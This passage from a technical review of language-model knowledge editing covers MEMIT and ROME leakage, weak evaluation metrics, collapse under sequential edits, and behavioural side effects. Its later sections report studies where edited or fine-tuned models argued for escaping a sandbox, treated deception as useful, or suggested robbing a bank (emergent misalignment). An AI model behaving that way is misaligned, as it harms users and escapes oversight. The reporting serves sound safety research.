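Both failures are common. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). On average, only 62.5% of the facts that should have followed from an edit did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed fixed went from right to wrong. MEMIT's figures were 58.2% and 65.9%. MEMIT looked much safer on CounterFact, where 10,000 edits lowered specificity by only about 10 points. But CounterFact checks for side effects on other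 subjects, while the newer test also covers other facts about the edited subject, such as the player's nationality.

### Leakage through overlapping keys

Part of the leakage follows directly from the MEMIT formula. For any key *k′* that enters the edited matrix, the output changes by

$$\Delta k' = R\,\big[K^T(C_0+KK^T)^{-1}k'\big]$$

The bracket holds one number for each edited fact, the share of that fact's change that *k′* receives. In the two-number example, the unedited key (1, 1) received 40% of a change meant for (2, 0).

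*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured how much keys overlap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using cosine similarity, which is 1 for keys that point the same way and 0 for keys at right angles. Keys of two different subjects had a similarity of about 0.04, so one edit should barely affect other subjects.

An edit is far more likely to affect other facts about the same subject. The key comes from the last token of the subject's name, and in a left-to-right model it cannot depend on the words that follow. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore produce the same key, and the update adds the same vector to both. After an edit to Jordan's sport, the model gives the right birthplace only if its later layers don't use that vector when completing the second prompt.

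The shared key also makes it hard to edit several facts about one subject, such as Apple's CEO and headquarters. One key cannot return two values, so a variant called MEMIT-Merge searches for a single value that yields all the new answers. Liu, Si and colleagues found that such values are fragile by adding random noise to them until the model's answers began to fail. An ordinary edit tolerated noise of length 93 on average, but a joint edit tolerated only 23. Rephrasing the prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the output by about 26, more than a joint edit could tolerate. The model could therefore complete the edited sentence correctly but fail when a user asked for the same fact.

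They attribute part of this shift to C₀, whose inverse magnifies differences in directions that seldom appear in ordinary text. Replacing C₀ with the identity matrix cut the shift to about 17. They also argue that C₀ isn't needed to protect other subjects, because their keys hardly overlap with the edited subject's key. That argument is less convincing for mass edits, where many small overlaps add up.

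### Attention drift

Leakage also arises in later layers of the network. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. When the text mentioned the tower, the edited model tended to place the Pyramids in New York too. They attribute this to attention drift, in which later layers attend too much to the edited subject and too little to the rest of the text.

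They edited 1,683 facts, one at a time, and ran three tests of specificity. The neighbourhood test, which is the usual one, uses prompts such as "The Louvre Museum is located in". The relation test uses prompts about another property of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. The distracted test puts the edited fact before the neighbourhood prompt. The model passes a test if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited object. The last column of the table shows results for their remedy, SADR (Selective Attention Drift Restriction).

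| Model | Test | Unedited (%) | MEMIT (%) | MEMIT with SADR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Neighbourhood | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| GPT-J | Relation | 79.7 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-J | Distracted | 62.0 | 38.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Neighbourhood | 87.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Relation | 92.7 | 17.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Distracted | 64.3 | 30.6 | 45.6 |

A single edit was enough to ruin the relation score while the neighbourhood score hardly moved.

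To find the cause, Wang and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME and copied parts of its internal activity into the unedited model. On the distracted test, copying the attention outputs of six layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.7 percentage points, while the whole edit lowered it by 5.3. Each attention layer has several heads, which weigh the earlier tokens independently. The more weight the most affected heads shifted to the edited subject, the more probable the edited object became. The correlation was 0.55 on the distracted test and 0.53 on the relation test.

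The researchers then restored the original attention weights in ten layers of the edited model. The edited object's probability fell by 54% on one test and 90% on the other. This is better evidence than the correlations because the experiment changed only the attention.

SADR adds a penalty to the search for the new value. If a head attends to the edited subject more than any head in its layer did before the edit, SADR penalises the KL divergence between that head's old and new attention weights. This reduced MEMIT's generalisation in GPT-J only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.2%. On the relation test, however, SADR recovered only about a sixth of what MEMIT had lost in GPT-J and about a quarter in Llama 3. On the distracted test, it recovered around two fifths.

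### Consequences that do not follow

Researchers call an edit's effects on other facts ripple effects. They usually test for them with RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. It has six criteria, which Park and Jo list in their work on diffusion models. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of these criteria with the example of an edit that gives the singer Prince a new sibling.

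| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is the new sibling's profession |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is the new sibling, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is the new sibling |
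| Preservation | Prince's other siblings are still his siblings |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

MEMIT does little to produce these results. Its search optimizes only for the new sibling's name, not for facts that follow from it, such as the sibling's profession. The question about Paisley Park Records is even harder because it doesn't mention Prince, so the model may not produce the key that the edit changed.

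Edits work in only one direction for a similar reason. "The CEO of Apple is" has Apple as its subject, while "Tim Cook is the CEO of" has Tim Cook. If their keys are nearly at right angles, as keys of different subjects usually are, a change for one has little effect on the other. So the separation that keeps an edit from affecting unrelated subjects also keeps it from carrying over to its converse. Meng and colleagues note that this applies even to symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suggest in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits are also one-way because they suppress the old fact without overwriting it.

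Huang and colleagues made 839 RippleEdits changes in batches of ten. They compared existing editors with their own method, JNO, which plans the new values for a fact and its consequences together. JNO allows smaller changes where an edited key lies close to the key of a fact that should stay fixed, and it refuses edits that look likely to fail. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Method | The edit itself | Logical generalisation | Multi-step questions | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
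|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO is a clear improvement, but even these scores overstate how well the editing methods work. Each request came with a list of related facts, and every method edited the consequences on that list along with the main fact. The scores therefore measure how well a method can write in consequences that someone has already worked out, not whether the model can infer them.

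An edit can fail by changing facts that should stay fixed or by not changing facts that should change with it, and avoiding one failure can make the other worse. Huang and colleagues grouped edits by how close the keys were. Facts that should have stayed fixed were disrupted more the closer they lay to the edited key, while facts that should have changed were updated best at moderate closeness. This is only a correlation, but it fits the formula, in which the same overlap produces both wanted and unwanted changes.

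### Damage across connected facts

Leakage also occurs when models are fine-tuned rather than edited directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, linking facts that share an entity. They then taught four recent models false facts, such as that France's capital is Lyon, and asked about connected facts that the models had previously got right.

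In Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the answers one link away from an edited fact became wrong, and so did 74.6% of those five links away. The error rate falls so slowly with distance that the links can explain only part of the damage. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted name, so some of the errors may just be differences in wording.

Surprisingly, facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to break than obscure ones. Similar names were not the main reason, since the similarity between two entities' names had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the answer broke. Penalising changes to the model's predictions on a small set of popular facts lowered the average error rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, while the same penalty on randomly chosen facts lowered it to 74.7%.

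### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that changing one fact harms so many others because a model arranges related things in a geometric pattern, and an edit bends the whole pattern to move one point. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the hidden states for the twelve months form a ring. The knowledge in a real model is too tangled to test this idea cleanly, so they built a small world in which they knew every fact.

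The world has 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in three different circular orders. In each order, every entity has eight relations, which point to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations, learned 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the order. It could also infer facts that did not appear directly in its training data, such as an anticlockwise neighbour from the clockwise one, and could often combine two relations. Its hidden states formed a ring that matched the circular order.

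Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts, mainly with ROME. In each experiment, one circular order contained the edited fact, the editing method used another as the knowledge to preserve, and the third served only as a test. They first corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly. Even these corrections lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average, and the ring had visibly broken up in the edited models with the lowest accuracy.

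To measure the distortion, they recorded the distance between every pair of entities' hidden states before the edit (*D*₀) and after it (*D*):

$$R = \frac{\|D - D_0\|_F}{\|D_0\|_F}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so *R* is zero if every distance stays the same. *R* accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy across the corrective edits.

Next they replaced correct facts with false ones and varied how far the new object was from the old one on the circle. The table gives averages for the order that the editor was supposed to preserve.

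| Steps between old and new object | Distortion *R* | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 |

Distortion grew with distance, but most of the increase came between one step and two. It was almost the same for the edited order and the test order. The link between distance and distortion also appeared with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another direct editor.

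To check this in a real model, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They edited prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of" so that the answer was one, two or three months too early. Each run made 36 edits in batches of four. As the error grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. They saw similar results in Mamba, a non-transformer language model, and found preliminary signs of shattering in tree-like knowledge about countries and their cities.

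The experiment gives a plausible mechanism for the wider damage but does not measure how much of it occurs in ordinary use. A two-layer model has little spare capacity, and the 36 calendar edits all alter the same small structure. Nishi and colleagues say their evidence supports a causal link between shattering and lost accuracy, but they do not claim to have proved one. If they are right, the harm depends on the new object as well as on the fact being edited, and changing December to November should do less harm than changing it to July.

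### Do the standard tests measure specificity?

The relation test showed that an edited model can have a good neighbourhood score despite serious damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the scoring is also flawed, because it compares the edited model with a fixed reference answer instead of with the model before the edit.

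One problem with specificity scores is that the model may never have given the reference answer, even before the edit. The unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the reference on only about a third of 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE. Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while checking each later one, can also inflate the scores. After "Massachusetts", a model can easily guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama 3 still scored 37.6% with teacher forcing on the questions where it disagreed with the reference.

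Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight on old knowledge, by a factor of 10,000. The usual specificity score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of prompts on which the model's most likely next token was the same before and after editing ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. At the usual setting of λ = 15,000, the specificity score fell by less than 2 points, but the top token changed on 23% of the prompts. With zsRE edits, it changed on 56%.

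The choice of measure affects which method looks best. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly equal standard scores, 87.2% and 87.7%, but AlphaEdit kept the same top token less often, 71.2% of the time compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. Liu, Xu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both datasets and found that the rankings by standard score were almost unrelated between the two datasets, while the rankings by top token agreed closely.

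Their measures have weaknesses too. They cover only the first token after the question, and a new top token may be a harmless change of wording. They also require the original model's predictions, which someone with only the edited weights cannot obtain.

### Do the standard tests measure success?

Tests of efficacy have similar faults. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used editing to correct the ones a model got wrong. Under realistic conditions, six methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama 2, although the usual tests report success rates of about 96%. MEMIT fixed 55.2%. Success also fell steeply on zsRE and CounterFact once the researchers changed how they scored the answers, so the harder questions were not the main reason for the gap.

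They tested the scoring rules on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B, editing each fact separately. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are percentages.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Stop supplying the correct earlier tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
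| Have another model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Stop cutting the answer off at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change matters because edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. That answer is useless to a reader, but the edit has still worked in some sense. MEMIT's 70.4% is the fairer measure of just whether the model now produces the new fact, and it is still far below 96.5%.

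## How an edit affects behaviour unrelated to the fact

Besides wrong answers about other facts, researchers have reported changes in how an edited model behaves, such as which topics it brings up and how it describes people. In the most alarming cases, which come from fine-tuning, the model recommends harm more readily. Direct weight edits have produced milder changes, though few researchers have looked for them.

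### Topic and tone after ten edits

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched for side effects that nobody had thought to test for. They used ROME to make ten edits from zsRE, one after another, to the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no chat training. One edit changed the year a Soviet missile entered service, and another changed the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edits worked by the usual measures, with efficacy rising from 35.8% to 98.3% and specificity averaging 80.3%.

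The researchers gave the original and edited models the same prompts, which included statements about personality and values, questions that invite common misconceptions, and the openings of Wikipedia sentences. They sorted the prompts into 200 groups. For each group, GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and described how the two sets differed. A second language model then received this description and one answer to a new prompt, and rated which of the two models the answer seemed to come from. It did this 200 times for each description.

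The result is an AUC, the probability that the ratings correctly order two random answers, one from each model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A description passed if its AUC beat chance after a correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those that passed. On average, 91 of the 200 descriptions passed. With the same procedure, only about 11 passed for a model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, so the procedure does not find this many differences in every model.

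The clearest change was in topic. The edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and it recast entertainers as exiles, prisoners or assassinated politicians. None of the ten edits mentions Belarus, so the model was not just repeating its new answers. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales. Pope and colleagues suspect that the question format of the edits caused this.

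They also report an "ethical drift", in which the edited model more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception. The evidence for this is much weaker, as these examples show:

| Subject of the prompts | Change in the edited model | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainers | Recasts them as political figures | 0.877 | 0.555 |
| Neuroticism | Replaces personal stories with diagnoses and test scales | 0.729 | 0.607 |
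| Maximising one's impact on the world | More often endorses spending every resource on it | 0.595 | 0.557 |
| Escaping a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) | Treats it as a prison and more often argues for escape | 0.584 | 0.492 |
| Doing wrong for a good outcome | More readily treats deception as a useful tool | 0.583 | 0.523 |

An AUC of 0.58 means that, given one answer from each model, comparing their ratings would identify which model wrote which answer only 58% of the time. The sandbox description did no better than chance on other groups of prompts.

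A conventional test would have missed even the larger changes. When Pope and colleagues measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as replies to the statements about personality and values, the average shift was about 0.015.

The validation shows that a description helps to tell the models apart, but parts of the description could still be false. GPT-5 also wrote the broader themes, including ethical drift, and nobody validated those separately. When other language models acted as the judge, the average number of validated descriptions per prompt collection fell from 29 to 14 or 17.

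General damage to the model may explain part of the result. The edited model repeated and contradicted itself more often, and Pope and colleagues did not compare the ten edits with a random weight change of the same size. A base model also has no settled character and continues a text in whatever voice seems likely, so a small disturbance could change the voice without changing anything like values.

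### Bias and safety after MEMIT edits

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, used MEMIT to change the gender, citizenship or field of work of real people in GPT-J. After one gender edit, the model introduced the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts about these people, written before and after the edits. On a scale where zero means no change, sexism rose by 0.51 after gender edits. After citizenship edits, xenophobia rose by 0.17, and racism and classism rose by smaller but statistically significant amounts.

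Most of the gender edits turned men into women, and most of the citizenship edits moved Europeans to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. GPT-J may already have written worse texts about women and about people from those regions. If so, the edits exposed an existing bias without making the model more biased in general. Halevy and colleagues also found that the edits weakened the model's knowledge of other people, but the rise in sexism and xenophobia concerns only texts about the edited person.

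These biases were accidental, but researchers have shown that deliberate edits can also add bias to a model. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) distinguishes edits that contain harmful information from edits that look harmless but lead a model to give harmful answers.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing how safety changes with the number of edits. The researchers applied up to 100 sequential MEMIT edits to chat models and ran two safety tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model picks the truth over a popular misconception, and ToxiGen checks whether it can recognise hate speech. The table also includes MMLU, a general knowledge test, and gives all scores as percentages.

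| Model | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20 | 39.2 | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 50 | 38.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
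| Mistral 7B Instruct | 100 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety, but the MEMIT scores hardly support this at 20 edits and only weakly at 50. At 100 edits, Mistral could no longer answer any MMLU question, yet its ToxiGen score had risen by 9 points. ToxiGen has only two labels, so a broken model can gain points by favouring one of them.

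The Llama 2 result is more informative, because the model's TruthfulQA score fell by 5.5 points while its general knowledge barely changed. But a multiple-choice test of whether a model picks the true answer doesn't directly measure how it treats its users.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change behaviour far more. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about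 car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

The finding is related to knowledge editing because fine-tuning and editing can both teach a model false statements, but it is not evidence about MEMIT. MEMIT calculates a change that links particular subjects to particular answers, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers rewards any change that makes such answers more likely, including a general tendency to act like someone who would give them. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction inside the model that corresponds to such a tendency. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

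### Fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods

Most factual edits look harmless, unlike insecure code and bad advice, which can hurt people. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether false but harmless statements can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B with LoRA on wrong answers to maths problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

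The researchers generated the wrong answers by instructing a model to answer incorrectly and then to make each answer worse, three times. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In examples from a smaller model, the mildest wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They also trained a control model on correct answers.

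The researchers measured the model's prior belief with multiple-choice questions on problems outside the training data. Each question offered the true answer and one answer from each level of wrongness, and they rotated the options so that their order would not matter. They measured belief in a false answer as the probability the model gave it compared with the true one. They also used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's hidden states whether the model represents a statement as true.

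After training, they asked the model two sets of questions unrelated to the training subjects, one from Betley and colleagues and one based on work at the UK AI Security Institute. For the models trained on maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the least wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 on the first set of questions and above 0.7 on the second. The models lost little general knowledge, so they had not simply broken down. Further tests examined the same relationship in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

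When the trained models wrote freely, they gave wrong answers of the kind they had learned, but they still favoured true answers in multiple-choice questions. The probe showed that the hidden states separated the training answers from true ones less clearly as the training answers became more extreme. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among these results internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

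### Changing one fact at a time

A second experiment came closer to knowledge editing. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly knew. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions and trained separate models on true and false answers. One false claim was that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union and never left.

They produced the false answers in two ways. In the *instructed* version, they told the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and to never admit that it was false. In the *immersive* version, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They again removed these instructions before training.

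This time they used the probe to measure how much of the old belief survived:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated statements}}$$

A positive value means that the hidden states still favour the true fact over the false one, and a negative value means the reverse. All the models stated the false fact when asked, but those with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. For the instructed version, the correlation was 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict.

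The immersive version moved most models below zero and caused less misalignment. This held for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second. In a closer check of two facts, general knowledge stayed within about a point of the original model's. Scores for following instructions were five to eight points lower than those of models trained on the true fact.

Filtering the training data would not have prevented the problem. In tests on seven of the facts, a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25% of any set of false answers as harmful, compared with 95.5% of a set of bad medical advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured the data against internal directions for traits such as dishonesty. This method could detect falsehood but could not predict which version of the data would cause more misalignment.

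The instructed answers came from a model acting deceptively, so they may contain traces of deception that the immersive answers lack. A simple word-counting classifier told the two versions apart with 89% accuracy, though it did little better than chance on facts it had not seen. A model trained on the instructed answers may therefore have learned a deceptive manner as well as a false fact. The comparison shows that the way a fact is taught matters, but it does not show that surviving belief is the reason.

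The two experiments also conflict on how probe results relate to misalignment. Misalignment was worst in the first experiment where the hidden states had moved furthest towards the falsehood, but in the second it was worst where they still favoured the truth. Disagreement between different measures could explain both results, but if so, a high probe score is not a reliable warning sign on its own.

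### Does the argument apply to direct edits?

One could argue that direct edits carry the same risk. An edit could make the model output one answer while its internal state still favours another. This conflict could affect the model's general behaviour, and the usual tests would miss it.

Direct edits probably leave a conflict, since MEMIT can install a new answer without removing what produced the old one, and it often fails to change the facts that should follow from the new answer. MEMIT also resembles the instructed version more than the immersive one, because it supplies a claim without a story in which it is true. But many real updates concern events after a model's training ended, so the model has no old belief to contradict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded such events, so their results don't cover this ordinary use of editing.

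It is much less certain that the conflict spreads. The correlations are strong, but the OpenAI results from Wang and colleagues point slightly the other way. Training GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice made it a little more misaligned than training it on obviously wrong advice, although a model should find obvious errors harder to believe. The difference may partly be due to scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned. The model may also simply learn to imitate someone who gives bad answers, as the toxic persona suggests, which would explain the misalignment without any internal conflict.

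The keys of different subjects hardly overlap, which should also limit how far a MEMIT edit spreads. An edit about Brexit, for example, should have very little effect on the answer to a question about how to make money quickly. Yet the drift after only ten ROME edits shows that effects can spread further than this reasoning suggests. That drift was mostly in topic and format, and there was only faint evidence of any change in values.

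The claim about testing has the best support. Editing research has traditionally measured only efficacy, generalisation and specificity, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. Recent comparisons still rely on these measures, including *ALOE* (2026), which compares ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on newer models such as Qwen3-8B. None of these measures would reveal that a model had become more hostile or kept bringing up Albania. This doesn't mean the changes are hard to detect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that standard misalignment tests can catch the broad misalignment they found, provided someone runs them after training.

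No one appears to have published a test of whether a large batch of MEMIT edits changes the general behaviour of a current chat model. Such a test would need to compare thousands of false edits with true ones and with random weight changes of the same size, using open-ended questions that mention none of the edited subjects.

It is also unclear whether reversing the edits would undo the changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which is encouraging for fine-tuned models. Pope and colleagues did not undo their ten ROME edits to see whether the original topics and tone returned.

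## What happens when edits accumulate

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in one operation, but corrections rarely arrive all at once, so whoever maintains a model has to edit weights that earlier edits have already changed. These edits can damage one another, and enough of them can wreck the whole model.

### Batch and sequential editing

Batch editing solves for all the facts together, starting from the original weights W₀. With the MEMIT formula, the weights after *t* edits are

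$$W_t = W_0 + R K^T (C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}$$

where K and R hold the keys and requested changes of all *t* facts. Sequential editing applies the formula to one fact at a time and adds each update to the weights that the last step left behind:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^T (C_0 + k_t k_t^T)^{-1}$$

Many experiments combine batch and sequential editing by adding facts in rounds of, say, 100. The editor solves for all the facts in a round together, then moves on to the next round.

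The two formulas give different weights because the inverse in the sequential formula contains only the current key. In the earlier example with keys (2, 0) and (1, 1) and requested changes *r* and *s*, a single batch gave the fact at (2, 0) 73% of *r* and 18% of *s*. Editing in sequence instead gives the updates *r*(0.4, 0) and then *s*(0.33, 0.33). The same fact then receives 80% of *r* and 67% of *s*, because the second update is calculated without the first fact's key.

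In practice, the requested values also differ. A sequential editor usually searches for each new value using the already edited model, so the value it finds depends on the earlier edits.

### Gradual forgetting, then sudden failure

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J one fact at a time. Along the way, they checked whether the newest edit worked, how many earlier edits the model still got right, and how well it did on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. They used four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records for ROME and one sample of 2,000 for MEMIT. No subject appeared twice, so a later edit never contradicted an earlier one.

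With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and did steadily worse on neighbouring facts. Then, after one particular edit, it lost almost all the earlier ones and could no longer do the language tasks, and further edits began to fail. This collapse came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run.

With MEMIT, sudden failure came after about 1,400 edits. Models edited with MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME, although some new edits failed from the start. GPT-J kept its language skills until the sudden failure, but the smaller GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before. Fine-tuning never caused a sudden failure, but at any point the fine-tuned model retained only a handful of its earlier edits.

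Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the edited layers' weights had moved from their original values. The distance grew slowly, then jumped at the point of failure. They suggest that layers trained together depend on one another's outputs, so a layer that changes too much no longer works with the rest of the network.

### Single edits that wreck a model

Gupta and colleagues tested whether ROME's failures came from accumulation by applying each edit that had triggered a failure to an unedited model. Each one broke the model immediately, so accumulation was not the cause. On average, these edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as ordinary edits did. The edit that had triggered MEMIT's failure did not break an unedited model, so that failure did come from accumulation.

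*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes a direct search for such edits. The researchers used ROME to edit GPT-J with one CounterFact record at a time, always starting from the original model, and measured perplexity after each edit. A few edits made perplexity extremely high, and one of the resulting models produced only nonsense when the researchers had it write text. Perplexity is a convenient warning sign because measuring it requires only ordinary text, not a list of facts to check. But it averages over many tokens unrelated to any edited fact, so a normal perplexity does not rule out leakage.

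*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the fault to ROME's code. The ROME formula uses the subject's key in several places. In some of them, the original code used the average key from prompts with random text in front, and in others it used the key from the bare prompt. The two keys are usually similar, but they differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the bare prompt, because transformers represent the first token unlike any other. The formula divides by a product of the two keys, and that product can then be close to zero.

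Suppose the average key is (2, 0), the bare key is (0.1, 2), and *C* is the identity matrix. Using the average key throughout gives a denominator of 4. Mixing the two gives 0.2, which makes the update 20 times as large.

Using one version of the key throughout removes the problem. r-ROME does this, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports 5,000 sequential r-ROME edits to GPT-J without a loss of general ability. For the facts that used to break the model, however, an edit that uses only the average key has little effect on the bare prompt, because that prompt's key is still abnormal. Putting random text in front of the prompt at test time raised efficacy on these facts to 100%, but generalisation was only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

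r-ROME also does not prevent damage from accumulated edits in general. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) compared methods on sequences of zsRE edits. The model got 4% of the edited facts right with r-ROME, none with MEMIT, and 91% with AlphaEdit. The paper's own method, which keeps the new facts outside the weights, reached 95%.

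### Growth of the weights

One sign of trouble is growth in the edited matrix's norm, a measure of its size equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J in rounds of 100. In layer 3, the norm rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000.

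Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to the information each sequential step discards. A batch solution is optimal for all the new facts and the old knowledge together, while a sequential step that leaves out earlier keys is optimal only for the current fact and the old knowledge. Successive steps can therefore keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

The proven upper limit on the norm grows in proportion to the number of edits if each step ignores earlier keys, but only with the logarithm of that number if each step includes them in the inverse. For a batch solution, the limit is constant.

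A case with one-number keys shows where these rates come from. Let every key be 1, let C₀ be 1, and let every edit request the same change *r*. If each step ignores the keys from earlier edits, it adds *r*/2, so 10,000 edits add 5,000*r*. If step *t* includes all the earlier keys, it adds only *r*/(*t* + 1), and the total is about 8.8*r*. A single batch of 10,000 edits adds just under *r*.

This is a worst case, because real edits do not all push in the same direction. The proofs also assume the requested changes stay below a fixed size, which is no longer true near collapse. But in experiments with 10,000 single edits, the methods ranked in the predicted order. When Liu and colleagues added earlier keys to MEMIT's inverse, the norm still rose sharply at around 6,000 edits. Editing success and accuracy on a sentiment test dropped steeply at the same point, though this does not show that the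 norm's growth caused the failure.

### Damage to the dominant singular directions

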